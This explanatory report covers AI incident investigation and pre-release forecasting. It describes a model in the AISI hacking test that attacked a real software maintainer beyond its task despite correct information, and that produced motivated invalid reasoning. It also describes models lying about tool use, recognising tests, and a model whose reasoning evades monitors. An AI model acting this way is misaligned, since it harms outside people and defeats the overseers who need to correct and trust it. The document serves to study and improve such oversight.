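An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows what testing rival explanations can involve. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well several models could solve a hacking challenge. It reported that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and in the worst case it targeted a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI (2026),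 no real-world harm resulted. Because this happened in a test, it does not strictly provide a lesson from deployment, but a laboratory could investigate a deployment failure in much the same way.

During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas". An obvious explanation was that the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. If so, better information should have led it to stop.

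In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step, edited it, and let the model carry on. They made as many as 16 edits, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task. A simulator with no internet access produced the responses to the model's actions, so the replays could not affect anyone.

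After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. It still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it mostly stopped, but continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

These results are strong evidence that an honest mistake isn't the whole explanation, because they contradict what that explanation predicted. The design is also much better than a plausible account of what went wrong in July, because researchers can rerun the model's decision many times and change only the information it has, which nobody can do with the original incident.

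The gap between answers and behaviour also appeared in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said that attacking would harm real people. But the result depended partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed clear evidence of a gap. If the researchers had asked only one of these questions, they might have reached a broader or narrower conclusion without knowing that the wording mattered.

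Poor reasoning ability was another possible explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the software project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it hardly favours either conclusion. Mythos 5 produced invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, which suggests that lack of ability was not the cause. The invalid arguments also all supported the conclusion that allowed Mythos 5 to continue.

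Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing the task influences what it concludes about the evidence. They have less evidence for this than they have against the explanation that it made an honest mistake. A general habit of assuming that its surroundings were simulated would also produce errors in the same direction. However, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated as it got further into the task, although the evidence did not support this, which counts against a fixed habit. But long tasks might affect a model's answers in other ways too. The researchers describe their evidence about causes in training as relatively indirect, and they can't verify that the model's written reasoning reflects what drove its behaviour.

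The entries below set out the case as a record of theory change. The first four summarise the investigation, with the habit of assuming simulation added as a rival explanation. The last two are suggestions that AISI did not make.

| Entry | The Mythos 5 investigation |
|---|---|
| Prior belief | The model attacked because it took real people for simulated ones |
| Observation | It also attacked in replays where, when asked, it answered that the attack would harm a real person |
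| Rival explanations | An honest mistake; weak reasoning; a habit of assuming simulation; reasoning influenced by the goal of finishing |
| Revision | Correct information is not enough to stop the model, and the goal of finishing probably influences its reasoning |
| New prediction | In a task that it can finish only if a person is real, its invalid arguments will favour "real" |
| What would reverse it | In such tasks, it keeps giving invalid arguments for "simulated" |

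The prior belief dates from after the incident but before the replays, so the replays can still test it. The proposed reversal would undermine the claim about motivated reasoning, but not the finding that the model went ahead despite having correct information. A good record should allow a laboratory to give up one part of a lesson and keep the rest.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task in 60% of runs, and Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never did. The later Anthropic models also showed much more evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognised the test as a test, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's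 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness explains the improvement. An honest record would list both explanations for this question and leave the revision blank for now.

People also have to explain why nobody stopped the model. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the common failure in this and several similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes as standard for AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the incident prompted AISI to change its testing protocols.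 That looks like double-loop learning, because AISI ended the runs that had gone wrong and also revised an assumption about how to test models safely.

### Time to investigate

Most laboratories won't investigate every incident this thoroughly, so they need a way to decide which ones deserve it. OpenAI published a procedure in September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it, and the company then classifies it as ready to disclose, needing a minor investigation, or needing a larger one. It aims to report ready cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving third parties, take longer. An employee who thinks an incident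 should be disclosed but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

Six days is enough to describe an incident but probably not to test several explanations of it. AISI published its investigation in October, nearly three months after the July test. Deadlines could therefore lead a company to settle for the first plausible cause. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, which partly addresses this problem. If that notice included the company's first explanation, readers could see how the investigation changed it.

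OpenAI seems to accept the general principle. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, quotes its view that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". If OpenAI explains an incident, that evidence would have to include the rival explanations and how the company tested them, or at least an admission that it had not tested them.

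### Published documents as prior declarations

Laboratories already publish a good deal about their plans, and their safety frameworks come closest to declaring M. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that the policies set out when to test models and when to halt development or deployment because of inadequate safeguards. If a company makes such commitments before training a model, outsiders can check them later. But a company that promises stronger safeguards for a dangerous model without saying why it expects them to work has declared little of F.

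A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, states a goal, whereas F has to include beliefs about what will achieve it. The specification is still useful as a fixed standard. OpenAI's alignment blog describes checking model behaviour in conversations against the Model Spec to find where the document gives too little guidance. In one case, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred. The model confidently described a different earthquake and repeated its answer each time the user questioned it. OpenAI can use this case to improve the specification, but to predict which change would stop the behaviour, it would need a theory of why the model persisted.

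Developers usually publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, when they release the model. By then it is too late to declare what they expected the tests to show. The card can serve as a prior declaration for the next model if the developer commits to repeating the same tests and states what results it expects.

A safety case could declare more of F, because its writers have to be able to defend each step of the argument, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) emphasises. If a company publishes its premises, readers can work out which one a later failure contradicts. Suppose a company argues that a model is safe because a monitor will catch dangerous actions and the model can't deceive the monitor. If the model later fools the monitor, that counts against the second premise, and the company can't plausibly claim that it never relied on that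 premise.

Companies also need to revise these documents, and some give general reasons in advance. METR found that developers expected to update their policies as they understood the risks better. OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to update it as the company's processes and legal requirements change. According to OpenAI (2026), this framework, published in May, shows how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, while its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

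New laws are a good reason to rewrite a policy, but a company learns nothing about its models from them. Readers can't tell from a general promise to update why a particular sentence changed. If a company raised a danger threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, it might have found that the old threshold was too strict, or it might have wanted to release the model. Readers couldn't tell which from a list of changes. The company would have to give its reason and evidence for each important revision, and say when the reason was legal or commercial.

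### A threshold met by expectation

A declared threshold can also depend on a forecast. Suppose a laboratory's safety policy calls for extra precautions once the laboratory observes or expects a large AI-driven speed-up in its own research. The laboratory then announces that it has met this threshold, based only on what it expects from future models.

This would be a fairly good use of a prior declaration. The policy already allowed either ground, and the laboratory said which one it was using. It did not present a forecast as something it had learned from experience. But the announcement would not be purely an admission against interest, because investors may welcome news that a company expects rapid progress.

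Readers would find it harder to work out how the laboratory's expectations had changed. They couldn't tell from the announcement alone whether the laboratory had seen no speed-up so far, had seen one below the threshold, or distrusted its way of measuring speed-ups.

The laboratory could record how large a speed-up it expects, by when, and what would change its mind. If the figures are too sensitive to publish, it could leave a dated copy with an outside evaluator. Unless the forecast includes a figure and a date, even a year of ordinary progress would not clearly show that it was wrong.

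## Predictions fixed before the results are seen

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often a new model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would misbehave in ordinary use. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated, for example, that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. Once people were using the model, OpenAI could compare that estimate with the actual rate.

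A registered prediction is a forecast that someone records before examining the results that will test it. It counts for more than an explanation fitted to the same results afterwards, mainly because it could have failed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind OpenAI's estimates and report how the forecasts for GPT-5.4 turned out. This is practitioner research done at OpenAI, but they registered their hypotheses with the Open Science Framework, a public repository that dates each entry, and published results that went against them.

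### Simulating a release

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2, the previous model, to plan a week of meals, and then asked what the ingredients cost at a local shop. The researchers delete everything after the second request, and the candidate, GPT-5.4, writes a new reply to that request. If it pretends to have looked up the shop's prices, the reply counts towards the forecast for lying about tools.

The researchers do this at points drawn at random from recent conversations, so that ordinary requests appear about as often as they do in real use. An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers add anything important to their list and freeze the grading instructions for each category. Another model applies those instructions, and the share of replies it flags becomes the forecast. After the release, the researchers use the same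 instructions to grade real conversations with the new model.

X → Y denotes replies by model X to conversations that began with model Y. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was the rate of misbehaviour in 5.4 → 5.2, its replies to conversations that began with GPT-5.2.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others concern deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before any of them had seen the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, so they can't count as registered predictions.

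### What the forecasts had to beat

A forecast can be accurate and still be useless if a simpler method does as well. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two alternatives. One assumes that the previous model's rates will not change. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already relied on for launch decisions. The test consists of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave, and covers nine of the categories, all of them disallowed content.

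Models fail these hard requests far more often than ordinary ones, so the researchers had to convert the test results into everyday rates. For each category, they fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Three points are a fragile basis for a forecast, so outperforming this method is less impressive than it sounds. For extremism, the test found no unsafe replies from any of the three models, and the line predicted 0.1 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 4.6.

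The team registered three hypotheses: that the simulation would beat the forecast of no change, that it would beat Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. To score a forecast rate *p* after finding *K* flagged replies among *N*, they calculated

loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower loss means the real count was less surprising given the forecast. The formula gives common faults more weight than rare ones, and this weighting mattered.

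### Hits and misses

The table shows some of the final figures for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, from the appendix in which Williams and colleagues list every category.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
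| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though the rate tripled. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as predicted.

Overall, the simulation did not beat the forecast of no change. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.6567). This result depends largely on three categories. The simulation did better on lying about tools and worse on fabricated facts by roughly the same amount, and it also did worse on calculator hacking, which left its average loss higher. Its forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of only 2.5, but this raised the average loss more than the error on calculator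 hacking did because fabricated facts are about nine times as common.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less.

In the paper's most favourable result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times. The older test, Challenging Prompts, was right in seven. But the 13 cases pool three releases, and only four come from the GPT-5.4 forecast. The simulation was right in all four of those and Challenging Prompts in two. In the nine retrospective cases, the simulation was right in eight and Challenging Prompts in five. Among the 14 smaller changes, Challenging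 Prompts did slightly better, with nine correct against eight.

A laboratory deciding whether to launch knows only which changes it has forecast to be large, not which will be, so it matters how often those forecasts come true. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, five rates at least doubled or halved relative to GPT-5.2's observed rates. Three of the five moved in the predicted direction, but fabricated facts and calculator hacking rose instead of falling. Three out of five is not much to base a launch on, although this comparison is harsher than the one behind the 12 of 13, which sets one simulation against another so that some shared errors cancel.

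The study also reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across all three releases. Common faults tend to stay common, so repeating an earlier release's rates can also give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the category figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is nearly the same for both methods, a factor of about 1.5.

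### Why the forecasts missed

The researchers can separate two sources of error because they also ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, the simulation 5.4 → 5.4:

forecast / observed = (5.4 → 5.2) / (5.4 → 5.4) × (5.4 → 5.4) / observed

The first ratio shows the effect of using conversations from the wrong model. The second shows how far the simulated setting differed from the real one, for instance in how web searches behaved. These differences caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the simulated setting had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

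That is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. The researchers suspect the main fault was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, and they say they have since fixed this. They can test whether the fix removes the large errors by making new predictions and checking them.

The method also simulates only one reply at a time. If a model gradually makes someone dependent on it, the conversations that show this may not exist until people have used that model for a while. This could partly explain why emotional reliance was about three times as common as forecast, although the study does not establish this. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

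### What OpenAI fixed in advance

The simulation beat Challenging Prompts on average loss and scored better in 6 of the 9 categories. If the two methods were equally good, the difference in each category would be as likely to favour one as the other. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to choose which method each of the nine differences favours, and in 24 of them the average favours the simulation at least as much as the observed average does. This gives p = 24/512 = 0.0469, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

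The hypothesis therefore has some support, but Williams and colleagues say that nobody should call the result confirmatory, given the history of the forecasts.

| Version | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First registration, 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

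The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, possibly a day after the release. It describes the registration as coming before the release, but the system card is dated 5 March, and the measurement period, which the team had set to begin seven days after release, began on 12 March. A one-day delay would hardly matter for the test, because no data from the measurement period existed yet.

The later revision matters more. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. It kept the same categories, hypotheses, measurement period, scoring rule and statistical tests. It says that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. If that is true, the revised forecasts are a fair test of the improved method. Outsiders can check the registration date, but they have to rely on the company's account of when its staff first saw the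 outcomes.

The revised forecasts are weaker evidence about what OpenAI knew at launch. The forecasts it had then were not clearly more accurate than either alternative. For harassment, the system card's estimate of about 47 was closer to the observed 63.4 than the revised forecast of 36.5 was, if the two used comparable measures.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates and copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. They corrected both mistakes, published all three sets of results, and based their main analysis on the corrected set, although it was less favourable to the simulation than the revised forecasts of 20 April. Readers can therefore see how each change affected the result, as recoverability requires.

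Even the corrected comparison is mostly evidence about one release. Three categories (sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism) account for about 97% of the simulation's total advantage over the older test. Any claim that simulation will work better for future models should count each release as one data point, and the study has blind forecasts for only one release.

### Looking for new faults

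The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted. The threshold of roughly 0.003% comes from the sample size. A fault at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance that it would appear fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. If there were up to ten new kinds of fault, the chance of missing at least one because it appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 5%.

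This calculation assumes that the audit catches every new fault that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is limited. Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model, before the release. But this is a single example of a fairly common fault that they already knew about.

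OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more demanding test of a related monitor, used on its staff's coding work. Researchers removed the description of each known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and checked whether the monitor still caught it. The monitor rated 95% of the serious cases as at least mildly worrying, but fewer than half as serious, and staff at the time mainly reviewed the cases it rated serious. The monitor and setting were different, but the result makes it hard to assume that a monitor would catch every unfamiliar fault.

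The third hypothesis was also about GPT-5.4, not the simulation. The audit found nothing new in real use, so the release could not test whether the simulation would reveal a new fault beforehand.

### Whose conversations and whose graders

The team left out business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, software built on its models, its coding product Codex, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. It also left out everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. People who want to hide what they are doing may well prefer temporary chats. Because the team applied the same exclusions to the forecasts and the outcomes, a good score gives little information about misbehaviour in the excluded conversations.

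OpenAI's own model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies both before and after release. Suppose that GPT-5.4 fabricates facts in 600 of every 100,000 replies and the grader detects half of them. The forecast and the measured rate will both be about 300, so the forecast will look accurate. The comparison tests whether simulated conversations resemble real ones, but it can't reveal a fault that the grader misses in both. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but the GPT-5.5 card warns that removing personal details from conversations may make some replies look like fabrications when they are not.

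An outside group could avoid some of this dependence by using public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT's models. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

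That is useful for such old data, but WildChat consists mostly of short chats. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks as for the rest. Outsiders also need OpenAI's help to check their forecasts, because only OpenAI has the real rates.

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four companies, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, and they admit that it may have favored its own answers. They got nearly the same order when they repeated the ranking with a second judge, but that judge was OpenAI's o3, which could easily have the same biases.

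### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness can make safety tests misleading because a model may behave well only when a request looks like a test. This awareness complicated AISI's comparison of Mythos 5 with later Anthropic models.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also looked for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

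| Measure | Real use | Simulated release | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says it is a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Most of the clues were fairly obvious, such as questions phrased like an exam or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Real conversations usually lack these clues because they come from users with actual problems. In the 5% of real conversations that the separate copy mistook for tests, people were often doing homework or trying out what the model could do.

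The close match between the first two columns matters more than the low numbers. If a model is suspicious equally often in simulation and in real use, its suspicion should distort the rates measured in both settings to a similar degree. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment. A new model continues conversations that contain an older model's replies, and a capable model might detect the change of style.

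Tasks that use tools are harder to disguise. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and it would be dangerous to let an unreleased model run them on live systems. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the results of some commands, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past results and read-only access to networks. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 also produced the simulated results, and a different model might spot flaws that it missed.

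By September 2026 OpenAI was using simulation for a much stronger model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. This weakens the comparison, because monitors often rely on that reasoning to detect deception. A model that left the evidence out would receive fewer flags both in the simulation and in real use.

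The outside evaluator Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples of Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, in a statement quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI. Apollo's tests were separate from OpenAI's simulation, which may well have looked more realistic to the model. Forkast also reports that Marcus Williams and Tomek Korbak, two of the main researchers behind the simulation study, have said publicly that they are deeply concerned that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

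### Scoring the next forecasts

Scoring forecasts for one release is a start, but a forecaster needs to be scored repeatedly to earn trust. OpenAI published its next forecasts in April 2026 in the GPT-5.5 card, where it called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. In July, OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly check those forecasts because it had changed the simulation so much that the real rates for GPT-5.5 were no longer comparable with its estimates.

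In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it reported no statistically significant change in harassment between the two models. Most of the drop between the forecasts therefore probably comes from a change in measurement.

OpenAI had good reasons to improve a method that could be wrong by a factor of 21. But it could have kept the old graders and run them once more on GPT-5.5's conversations, even if it no longer trusted them. Without such a rerun, a company that improves its method before every release may never have to score a forecast. OpenAI has promised to prioritize making such checks possible in future.

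The July card contains predictions that others could hold OpenAI to. OpenAI expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and poor responses about mental health to fall by about 40%. It used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for testing several categories, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance. It also reported a median simulation error of a factor of only 1.2, but this came from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so it leaves out any error from a change in what people ask.

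OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Rarer faults need other kinds of evidence.

### Rates without causes

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and it did. The study does not explain the increase. New training data, a reward that favoured confident answers or a change to the tools themselves could each have produced the same forecast and the same outcome. The researchers could predict the rate without a theory of what caused it because they could run the model itself.

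A forecast of how often a model will lie may be enough for a launch decision. A company that expects lying to triple can delay the release whether or not it understands the cause. But if it later claims to have learned how to stop models from lying about tools, an accurate forecast is no evidence for that claim.

A change in the observed rate isn't enough to identify its cause. Williams and colleagues found that, in a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than it did between one model and the next. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so even the weekly variation has several possible explanations.

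The same method could test a causal explanation if a laboratory changed only one thing. Suppose OpenAI suspected that a particular reward had taught GPT-5.4 to lie about tools. It could train a second version without that reward, register a forecast that lying would fall from about 200 to below 100 per 100,000 replies while harassment stayed the same, and then run both versions on the same conversations. If the second version lied just as often, OpenAI would have good reason to doubt its explanation before releasing either version.

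## What part users and other affected people take

The users whose conversations OpenAI used to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour did not choose which kinds of misbehaviour to count, and they did not help interpret the results.

People can take a larger part than that. In the earlier example, a chatbot agrees too readily with patients who plan to stop their medicine. The laboratory might only observe patients by reading their conversations, collect feedback through a thumbs-down button, or consult patients by asking which of four answers they prefer and why. It might also share the work with them, so that they help decide what the problem is, what to measure and what the results mean. A patient who helps interpret her conversations can correct the laboratory, which she couldn't do if it only read them.

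### Arnstein's ladder

In the 1960s, American officials often claimed that residents had taken part in planning the renewal of poor neighbourhoods. Sherry Arnstein had advised the federal government on one of these programmes, Model Cities, and thought most of the claims were hollow. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), she ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the outcome.

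On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation (manipulation and therapy), officials put residents on powerless committees to win their support, or treat the residents as the problem. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), which Arnstein called tokenism, residents may get information and give their views, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents have real power only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

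She expected people to make similar demands of big business, but she did not write about AI, so the placements below are an inference.

| What people do | Closest rung | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Let a company use their conversations | None, or informing if the company explains what it is studying | They supply data but no opinion about the study |
| Rate answers with a thumbs up or down | Consultation at most | The company hears a verdict on a question it chose |
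| Answer a public consultation on model behaviour | Consultation | They can give reasons, but the company decides |
| Sit on a user panel that advises | Placation | The company judges whether their advice is feasible |
| Sit on a user panel with an agreed veto | Partnership | The company can't change the rules alone |

Users have a good deal of control over their own chats. But as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the limits on how users can direct the model. For comparison, residents in Philadelphia negotiated five of the eleven seats on the city's policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and a veto over plans before they went to the city council.

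Arnstein especially criticized attitude surveys, which she called a "window-dressing ritual" when officials used nothing else. In survey after survey, poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most did not know what else was on offer, and Arnstein thought they might have answered differently had they known that free health insurance was possible. Surveys about AI can have the same weakness. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64% feared AI would cost people their jobs and 56% feared cognitive dependency. Anthropic can learn from those figures what worries people, but not what they would want it to do if they knew the options.

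Arnstein's ladder ranks participation by how much power people have, not by how much others learn from them. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which often nobody else nearby would do, so they and the planners agreed to create new credit institutions instead. Arnstein classes this as consultation, only the fourth rung, even though the residents had corrected the planners' diagnosis. A panel with a veto could have more power and still teach a laboratory nothing comparable.

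### A consultation on the Model Spec

OpenAI treats public input as part of iterative deployment, because it revises the Model Spec using what it learns from real use and feedback. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's largest published exercise of this kind. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests without reading the Spec, explained the rankings, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer.

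OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns and suggested changes to the Spec. In the other, a researcher read the responses and did the same. The researcher noticed from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

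The participants therefore had some effect on the rules, but their effect on the model is unknown because OpenAI announced changes to a document without reporting whether they changed any model's behavior.

The 80% figure is also weaker evidence of public agreement with the Spec than it seems. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. Its rankings may have matched participants' rankings partly because it had learned what people usually like. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the answers without the Spec. If the match stayed near 80%, the figure would be little evidence that participants agreed with the Spec itself.

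OpenAI admits that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It could have asked a few months later, when 685 of them returned for a follow-up with 297 new people. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked both groups to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. When the participants' earlier criteria favoured one answer over another, people preferred that answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the criteria do carry over to new answers and new people, though only modestly. The follow-up didn't test whether OpenAI had understood the participants when it changed the Spec.

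Hitzig and colleagues published about 15,000 criteria, along with a shorter version that keeps at most four compatible ones for each request. They warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. For example, one request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version includes one criterion that the model should give the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice, and another that it should leave out religious commentary. The short version omits both, so someone who reads only that version can't tell that participants disagreed.

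Other consultations give people more time and information. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in small groups after reading balanced briefings and questioning experts. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, they preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial ones with safeguards such as requiring a person's approval before the agent completes an action. A survey that asked only whether people wanted AI agents to handle their money would probably have missed that condition. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part, but the announcement reports no product changes. A 2025 citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland went further by meeting in person for four full days, according to its co-organiser, the EPFL AI Center.

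The clearest evidence that public input affected a model comes from a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reports that in some areas its answers were less biased than those of the standard model. But in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she complains that Anthropic wrote the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 with a small internal team, the model itself and a few outside experts, but not with users.

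### Two arguments for involving people

The epistemic argument for participation is that people notice harms and meanings that a laboratory misses. The moral argument is that people exposed to a risk should have a say in it. Either argument could hold without the other. Patients would deserve a say about risks to their health even if they had nothing new to tell the laboratory, and a laboratory might learn a great deal from reading patients' conversations without giving them any say.

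The two arguments also lead to different choices of participants. To find out why people stop taking their medicine, a laboratory would learn more from twenty people who have stopped than from a thousand who have never taken any. To satisfy the moral argument, it has to hear from everyone at risk, or from people who can fairly speak for them.

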